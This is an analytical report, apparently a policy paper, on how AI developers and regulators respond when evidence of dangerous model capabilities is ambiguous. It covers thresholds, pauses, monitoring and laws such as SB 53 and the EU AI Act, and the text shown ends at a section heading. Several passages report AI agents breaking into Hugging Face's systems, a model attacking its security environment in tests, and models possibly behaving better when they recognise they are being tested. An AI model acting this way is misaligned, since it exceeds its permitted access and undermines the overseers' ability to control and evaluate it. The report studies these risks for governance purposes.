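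They ended up more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new reports, especially because these cover models used only inside the company.

The argument about incentives is persuasive, but it applies to any policy under which a company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. Under version 3.4, crossing a threshold still brings some burdens, including outside review, so the incentive is weaker but not gone. Letting an independent assessor decide whether a model has crossed would reduce the incentive without weakening the consequences. Williams and Freund want Anthropic to do more to help create organisations able to review its reports.

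Anthropic could still pause after dropping the promise, as version 3.1 made clear. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. But customers, rivals and regulators cannot plan around a pause that depends on the company's discretion.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

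OpenAI's framework also had "low" and "medium" levels until April 2025, when OpenAI removed them because they played no part in its safety work. The WHO review committee had similarly recommended fewer pandemic phases.

When it is unclear from the evidence whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can order a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour, or outside testing. The group makes its recommendation before release, so release is presumably delayed until the deep dive is finished. OpenAI does not set a time limit for the deep dive or say which safeguards apply to internal use in the meantime. It promises that if it finds a model underperforming on tests, it will either overcome this or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

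OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. If "likely" means more than 50%, OpenAI could start much too late. In the earlier invented example, the developer's best choice was to start building filters once the chance of needing them reached 13%. However, the promise doesn't prevent OpenAI from starting sooner.

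OpenAI defines some thresholds in ways that give little warning. One sign of Critical self-improvement is a full generation of progress, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example). The pace must last several months. If confirming it took three months, about three new generations of models would arrive in that time. OpenAI therefore also includes an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but that sign is harder to define precisely.

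The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that by 18 August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. OpenAI was revising its rules while deciding whether a model had reached the level they covered, which suggests it started too late.

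Its safeguards from November 2026 include a system that automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, 日本時事新聞 reports. This trigger does not require anyone to judge how capable the model is. Such a rule suits events that monitors can observe directly, but it is much harder to observe whether a model could guide a novice through making a weapon.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

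Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is based on "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given way. "Early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to each level. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below the critical level, in case a model reaches that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

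When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. Most of these plans centre on applying safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may be only to adjust the alert threshold.

This buffer covers the time between assessments, but safeguards may take longer than that to build, so Google DeepMind could get its warning on time and still not be ready. In an account of the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying some safeguards before models reach critical levels, which makes being unprepared less likely.

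In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", which are different from alert thresholds and cover smaller harms that the company calls "significant" instead of "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the addition. But it notes that the biological tracked level is nearly identical to the critical one except for the word "significant", and that the company does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against critical and tracked levels.

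The company considers a model's risk acceptable if an assessment indicates that the model has not reached any level, and requires adequate safeguards if the assessment indicates that it has. There is no separate rule for an inconclusive assessment. An alert threshold prompts closer study, but it doesn't determine whether the company may release the model in the meantime.

By contrast, a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control, so doubt alone is enough to trigger a response. The company then assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if internal use would otherwise be too dangerous. Weak evidence leads to a modest response here, as the cost rule would recommend. However, the GovAI review calls the definition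 vague because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached this level. The review also finds no indication of who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

### A comparison with Ansoff's scheme

The table shows what the three policies do at each of Ansoff's states of knowledge.

| State of knowledge | What the developer knows | What this triggers | Type of response |
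|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of a threat | Stronger models may bring some new danger | Google DeepMind looks for further kinds of risk | Awareness |
| Source of the threat | A type of ability may be dangerous, but the threat is poorly understood or hard to measure | OpenAI's research categories: further study and better tests | Awareness |
| Concrete threat | A model may be approaching a defined level | OpenAI starts work on safeguards; Google DeepMind prepares a response plan | Readiness |
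| Concrete response | A model has reached the level, and suitable safeguards exist | OpenAI and Google DeepMind require safeguards; Anthropic maintains ASL-3 | Direct action |
| Concrete outcome | The developer can estimate the results of its response | No policy waits for this, though Anthropic weighs benefits against risks in its reports | No additional response |

The table does not include flexibility, Ansoff's term for measures that would help against many versions of a threat. In his scheme, knowing the source of the threat is enough to justify them. For an AI developer, they might include better security for all its models and a system for vetting users. Companies take such measures, and Anthropic's Roadmap includes several, but test results do not trigger them.

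OpenAI's rule for Critical models departs from Ansoff in the other direction. It requires a halt because nobody has yet specified an adequate response, whereas Ansoff thought direct action outside the firm becomes feasible only once there is a concrete response. The difference makes sense because an AI developer that pauses stops at least its own contribution to the danger, while a maker of vacuum tubes could not stop the transistor by pausing its own work.

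Likelihood remains unclear in the zone of ambiguity, and Ansoff's states do not measure it. The policies also distinguish few levels of likelihood. Moving from High to Critical, or from a tracked to a critical level, reflects a greater ability or a worse harm rather than stronger evidence about the same ability.

For release decisions, threshold policies mostly apply all the safeguards for a given level at once. A buffer or a rule-out standard makes them apply earlier, but not in stages. Preparation is more gradual, since a model that is only approaching a threshold can prompt more tests and early work on safeguards.

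A single threshold that switches safeguards on can be good enough when those safeguards are ready and not too burdensome. Restriction met this condition in the earlier example, where it was the best response across a wide range of probabilities. Such a threshold is much less suitable when the developer can only continue or halt. Anthropic acknowledges that, for automated AI research, it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

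### Fixed rules and judgement

Anthropic has moved from fixed tests and a numerical buffer to reasoned arguments. OpenAI still sets indicative scores but relies on all the evidence for its final decision, and Google DeepMind may base its alert thresholds partly on expert opinion. A company that uses judgement can discount a broken test, take account of new research and avoid false alarms like the one the replication threshold would have caused.

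Fixed rules make failures easier to see. Anthropic could report that its tests were three days late and that it had not established a sixfold buffer only because its policy specified both the deadline and the size of the buffer. Showing that the company had breached a requirement to make "informal estimates" would be much harder.

Judgement also allows developers to keep testing until they get a result they like. In the earlier invented example, dangerous models failed the harder test 40% of the time. If a developer ran three independent versions and cleared any model that failed at least one, it would clear 78% of dangerous models. This could happen without anyone lying about a result, if managers found a reason to order another study after each worrying result and stopped after a reassuring one.

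A company can prevent this without setting a score that counts as dangerous. Before testing begins, it can state how many tests it will run, how it will combine their results and when it will decide. It can also specify which safeguards apply until then. Anthropic has done this for biological weapons by keeping ASL-3 in place, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide more of this case by case.

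## What companies did when they could not rule a capability out

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made public decisions while the evidence about a model was still ambiguous. In 2025 each company had to decide how to treat models that might help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2026 OpenAI faced the same problem with cyberattacks, and Anthropic faced it with the automation of AI research.

### Biological weapons in 2025

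Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. The company had been able to show that every earlier model was below the ASL-3 threshold. It could not show this for Opus 4, which had more knowledge of biology and scored higher on the company's tests, but it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold either. The tests measured the model's knowledge but did not show whether a novice with its help could obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Under the rule-out standard in Anthropic's policy, this uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards.

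According to Anthropic's current policy, the safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights. Most customers never ask about dangerous biology, so the burden fell mainly on Anthropic's engineers, who had been preparing for at least seven months, and on biologists whose legitimate questions the filters blocked. The exemptions help these biologists, but someone has to vet who gets them.

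Anthropic never established whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and its wet-lab trial did not settle the question. The company has learned more about its filters through a Roadmap goal it completed in October 2026. For that goal, it built an automated system to attack the filters and compared the system's results with those of outsiders it had paid to attack them between 20 April and 11 September. The system should help Anthropic find holes faster, though a well-funded attacker could presumably build something similar.

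OpenAI's decision followed a clearer warning. In April 2025 it described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. That June, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, and treated it as High in biology, though it said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

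The word "treated" separates a decision about safeguards from a finding about what the model can do, so a company can act early without defending a claim it cannot prove. OpenAI used the same word in February 2026, when it deployed the first model it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. The drawback is that a list of models rated High mixes demonstrated capabilities with suspected ones.

Later evidence has made the precaution look sensible. After these decisions, the uplift study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that AI gave substantial help with stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. But the study tested a newer model, so it can't show whether the models of mid-2025 were dangerous.

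### Astra when the danger was only possible

OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical for cyberattack if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

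In the first week of August 2026, internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed large gains in programming and cybersecurity. After considering these results and expert opinions, OpenAI concluded overnight that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this on 7 August. The results were preliminary and did not establish how many kinds of system Astra could break into or how much human help it would need.

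OpenAI continued some work on Astra but set stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet them. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

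A pause of this kind has a built-in way to end, because each piece of work can restart when it meets the requirements. By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing had restarted, but OpenAI said a significant number of jobs were still waiting. The company moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first, which makes sense because stopping that research would delay the work needed to end the pause.

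The new monitoring system includes a rule-out standard for individual jobs. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass worrying cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing a single job does little harm, so it is reasonable to do it on weak evidence.

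### The incident behind the two-week pause

A July incident that did not involve Astra makes it harder to tell what the Astra results caused. OpenAI models under test compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access. It later stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

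When OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had determined Astra was Critical, and that OpenAI's framework committed the company to pausing at that level. But in its own statement that day, OpenAI said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold.

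OpenAI's explanations of the pause are not entirely consistent. It told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on 1 September it said the two-week pause came after the incident and was meant to strengthen its training infrastructure. Axios also reports that, in the week of the Astra announcement, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

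Most likely, the incident started the slowdown and the Astra results made it stricter. That would make the two-week pause weaker evidence that a company will stop training because of an ambiguous test. The clearest response to the test itself was the partial pause of 7 August.

OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for either. It has published only one number, the overhead of roughly 20% for monitoring.

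### What moved the judgement from possible to met

On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It was the first model the company had placed at that level.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that uses known software flaws. Its training data could have included material about those flaws, so the score might partly reflect memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

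Some invented figures show why the second test was worth building. Suppose OpenAI initially put the probability that Astra was Critical at 25%. If 90% of Critical models and 45% of others would get a perfect score on the old test, a perfect score has a likelihood ratio of only 2 and raises the probability to 40%. If, among models with a perfect score, 80% of Critical ones and 10% of the rest would do well on the new flaws, doing well has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability from 40% to 84%.

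OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both, which it could not have memorized, and turned them into working attacks. This result comes much closer to meeting the framework's first condition than any benchmark score does.

Even so, the finding required some judgement. The condition refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of all severity levels, but the published evidence covers only a few systems. Browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software, so success against them makes success elsewhere more likely. The published benchmark results also come from a version with features that OpenAI reserves for approved defenders. This is the right version for judging what a model can do, but an ordinary customer would get less help.

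### Release under restrictions

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. It planned to offer Astra widely soon, but to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and then to a programme for defenders.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks in one set of attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but about one request in 12 still got through. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Besides refusals, OpenAI uses classifiers, stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and monitoring across conversations. The published refusal rate does not reflect all these layers.

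OpenAI also tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Even zero attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. A model that recognised the test might also behave better there than in real use.

OpenAI acknowledges in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the restrictions will prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own weaknesses. The safeguards may also interrupt harmless work unrelated to cybersecurity, especially long tasks. OpenAI can loosen these limits as it learns which interruptions are unnecessary.

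OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and, in the same document, declared the safeguards adequate. The finding therefore caused no new halt. All the pauses came earlier, when it was still uncertain whether the threshold had been met.

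That is partly how a rule-out standard should work, since the company takes precautions first and investigates afterwards. It also means OpenAI announced a potentially very expensive finding only once it believed it could meet the requirements. There is no public evidence that it held the finding back, but the company judged both the danger and the safeguards itself, so outsiders cannot check.

Despite the August controls, OpenAI had an incident with a research model in September. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again, from 20 September to 1 October.

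### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's AI research threshold depends partly on how fast the company's models improve, so testing a single model cannot settle whether it has been met. The company will consider it met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost, or if there is what it calls "dramatic acceleration".

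For acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which its models' overall capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. It compares the new rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

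Doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. In the policy's example, effective compute grows ninefold a year, with computing power and algorithmic efficiency each contributing a factor of three. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 81-fold growth. If computing power still grows only threefold, efficiency must grow 27-fold, or as much in one year as it previously did in three.

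Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two are equally important, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of efficiency gains takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times, or perhaps ten by now because improvements get harder to find. Staff at Anthropic have informally reported a figure of about 12.

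The same formula is a reason to worry about relying on this threshold for early warning. If AI only doubled researchers' effective labour, overall progress would speed up by about 21%, which would be very hard to distinguish from noise. By the time the pace of overall progress has doubled, AI is already doing most of the research work.

### From the first signs to METR's assessment

Earlier indicators were crude. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Code is easy to count, but much of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before. A month earlier, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little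 evidence, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

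In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

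METR published its main findings on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work with access to Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's time, and included 15 interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure was at least two. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

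Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent change look too big. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Under the 1.9 estimate, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic's threshold doesn't require AI to cause the entire doubling, however, so the company could meet it even if AI alone had less than doubled the pace.

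The measurements cover well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also quote METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding the acceleration back.

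Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing and could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

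### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's position changed across the documents it prepared for a public sale of its shares. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently and had not seen the redacted evidence, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

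The determination came four days later, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As Zinner quotes it, Anthropic relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of existing models. The day before, Anthropic had said in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold but was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

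Counting expected progress gives the threshold a kind of safety buffer. A benchmark score measures a finished model, so the research behind it was done months earlier. A company that waited for several such scores would learn only much later that its research had sped up. But outsiders have to trust the forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted forecasts that METR had seen.

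Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The share sale may have influenced the disclosure, since investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its offering documents. At the expected price of $70 to $78 a share, the offering was worth about $58 billion to $64 billion.

Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes security research, alignment tests, public reports and the automated attacks on its filters. It also includes keeping central logs of the company's AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and the implications, and would report further. Its policy does not require a pause at this threshold, but the company also paused the general release of new advanced models that month.

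The burden of the planned measures is hard to estimate because Anthropic has published no figures and would probably want much of the security work anyway. It is too early to know whether the forecast was right. If progress slows in 2027, the determination will have been a false alarm, but the logs and security research would still be useful.

### Fast and slow responses

The table compares what the companies acted on and how long they took. It includes the July incident because that incident led to the longest pause in training that summer.

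| Case | Signal | Time to respond | Can the company undo the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology, 2025 | Tests no longer excluded the danger | At release, after at least seven months of preparation | Mostly |
| OpenAI, biology, 2025 | Models close to helping novices | About three months | Mostly |
| OpenAI, July 2026 incident | Harm to another company's systems | Immediately | Yes, except for the lost time |
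| OpenAI, Astra | Strong preliminary tests and expert opinion | Overnight | Yes, except for the lost time |
| Anthropic, AI research | A trend and forecasts | Almost four months after METR thinks a crossing was plausible | Little to undo so far |

Companies acted fastest after the incident and the Astra tests. Both pointed to a specific danger, and the obvious first response was to stop the affected work until it was more secure. The biology safeguards took longer to build, but the companies had started early enough to have them ready at release. In these cases, the speed of a response seems to have depended more on how much preparation it needed than on how strong the evidence was.

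The AI research case was the slowest, and it followed a different standard. Under the rule Anthropic used for biology, the plausible crossing in July would have triggered its measures. Instead, Anthropic waited until it expected the doubling. At twice the old pace, the 118 days from 15 July to 10 November would bring nearly eight months of progress by earlier standards. The delay may have done little harm, since Anthropic had already begun some of the planned measures. But waiting uses up lead time especially quickly when a threshold depends on a rate of progress.

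Companies can respond differently to similar worries. A few days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that both companies had recently had security incidents in testing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in the article that a good pause has no fixed length and gives a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Outsiders who haven't seen each company's evidence can't tell whether Anthropic had better safeguards or a lower standard.

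Most of the responses were reversible in principle. OpenAI ended its training pauses within weeks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has withdrawn its biological safeguards, and Anthropic has committed to keeping its own at least as strong. A removable safeguard may still last for years if no test can show that it is unnecessary.

These cases can't show how often companies respond well to ambiguous evidence. There are only a few, from two companies, and none has ended in a confirmed false alarm or a catastrophe that would settle whether the response was right. The companies also ran most of the tests and chose what to publish.

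The biggest gap in the public record is the signals that companies ignored. A company that acts on a worrying result usually has a reason to announce it, but it may never disclose a result that its managers dismiss. Anthropic's August report is a rare exception, because METR, an outside organization, had read the private version. Without METR's review, the public would have seen only the statement that acceleration was below a factor of two, and would not have known that Anthropic thought it might be higher.

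## What regulators can do before the evidence is conclusive

Regulators usually learn about a dangerous capability after the developer does, and often only because the developer reports it. Even developers can be slow to notice a problem. According to Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible.

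Governments also act more slowly than companies. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and a narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. If the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it more than quadrupled between those dates. A company can delay its own release on a hunch, but an agency needs legal authority to delay it and reasons that a court would accept.

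A regulator can bind every developer, including those that would ignore a warning, but its mistakes also affect all of them. In the earlier invented example, monitoring was worthwhile once the probability of danger reached 2%, and restriction once it reached about 8%. Suppose a rule has to treat ten models alike, and one has a 20% probability of being dangerous while the other nine have 1% each. The average is 2.9%, which justifies monitoring all ten but not restricting them. If the regulator could identify the suspicious model, it could restrict that model alone, so it has good reason to collect information before imposing heavier rules.

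A state has five main steps available, roughly in order of how much they burden developers.

| Step | Example | Evidence needed | Who decides | Does the power exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require information | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | None about a particular model | Legislators set the duties; state agencies receive the reports | Yes in California; from January 2027 in New York |
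| Test models | British and American testing institutes | None | Usually the institute and the developer together | Mostly by agreement; by law in the EU |
| Require risk assessment and safeguards | The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | That the model is powerful enough to be covered | The developer first, then the European Commission | Yes |
| Prepare defences | A faster move to new encryption | A plausible threat | Governments and the owners of the systems at risk | Yes, for a government's own systems |
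| Restrict or halt a model | The EU AI Act; informal American reviews | In the EU, that the step is "necessary and appropriate" | The European Commission; the US administration | Yes in the EU; the American legal basis is unclear |

### Requiring information

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, places duties on AI developers without requiring anyone to show that a particular model is dangerous. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

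The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A worrying biology score would not qualify, and the Hugging Face break-in might not have either. Early warnings are more likely to reach the state through the regular summaries, which contain the developer's own interpretation of its evidence.

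Whistleblower protection helps regulators learn of some warning signs that companies would otherwise never disclose. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger, so an employee whose managers dismissed a bad result has a legal way to tell the authorities. The employee still has to be confident enough to speak up while the evidence is ambiguous.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The legislature's original version would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

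In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues mainly argue that regulators should start by gathering information. They recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that help governments make better decisions later. They count modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries as evidence, so a government need not wait for observed harm before acting. They also want outsiders to verify what companies publish, and legal protection for independent evaluators who test models in good faith. Existing regulators could use incident reports to find where they lack the powers to respond.

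Requiring disclosure makes sense as a first step because it burdens developers much less than restriction and can change later decisions. However, neither state's law specifies what the government should do when a report is alarming, so a state could collect excellent evidence and still have no power to act on it. Many countries have not yet taken even this first step. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that fewer than 30% had the ability to control how AI is deployed.

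### Testing by governments

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced models themselves. Their testers can try elicitation methods the developer didn't use and draw on classified knowledge of weapons. They are therefore most useful when a developer reports a reassuring result, because they may find an ability the developer missed.

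Both institutes have worked mainly through agreements with companies. They do not need evidence of danger to start a test, but a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can refuse access or grant it too late for the results to affect a release. The institutes also cannot block a release themselves.

American intelligence agencies may have more influence. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but does not identify its legal authority.

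### Requiring safeguards, and stopping a model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. Developers that sign the Code define levels of risk, add a safety margin for uncertainty and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also report serious incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework showing how its practices fit the Code and California's law. The framework covers cyberattack, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

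The developer still makes the first judgement, but the Commission can overrule it, and the Act requires different amounts of evidence at different steps. A panel of independent scientists can issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model. The Commission can request safeguards if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

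The EU AI Act comes closer than any other law to a graduated response. It sets a low standard for regulators to ask questions and a higher one for them to require changes. But it doesn't define how probable a danger must be to count as "serious and substantiated", and the powers are too new to have much of a record. They also cover only the European market, so withdrawing a model there would not stop its developer from using it internally elsewhere.

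### Deciding when to move up

Anthropic plans to propose a "regulatory ladder", a set of government policies that become more demanding as the risk from AI increases. The idea fits the cost rule, but if the evidence is ambiguous, a company and a regulator that accept every step could still disagree about which step applies. A useful version would specify what evidence triggers each step, who judges that evidence, and what happens until they decide.

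Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, proposes in Oman Observer that the federal government convene an AI risks council every week. Its members would be technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what the government should do now if it were true.

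Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in that evidence, and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks the council would not need a new agency or a new law. Her model is a group she set up at CISA, in which competing companies shared sensitive information about cyberattacks.

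Giving one person responsibility addresses the common failure in which people notice a signal but nobody acts. But Easterly supports the idea with the warnings before September 11, the Challenger accident and Fukushima, which are easy to pick out in hindsight. A council that looked for the most dangerous explanation every week would probably raise many false alarms, and its members might stop taking them seriously. It would help to record every scenario, including those that came to nothing, and check later how often the council was right. Without a new law, the council also could not compel companies to take part.

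### Preparing defences

A government can strengthen its defences without proving anything about a particular model. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers the agency would need to shut the computers down.

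Official planning methods can hinder early action. Britain's national risk assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. A two-year horizon is too short for planning some defences. Replacing encryption across a country, for example, takes many years.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

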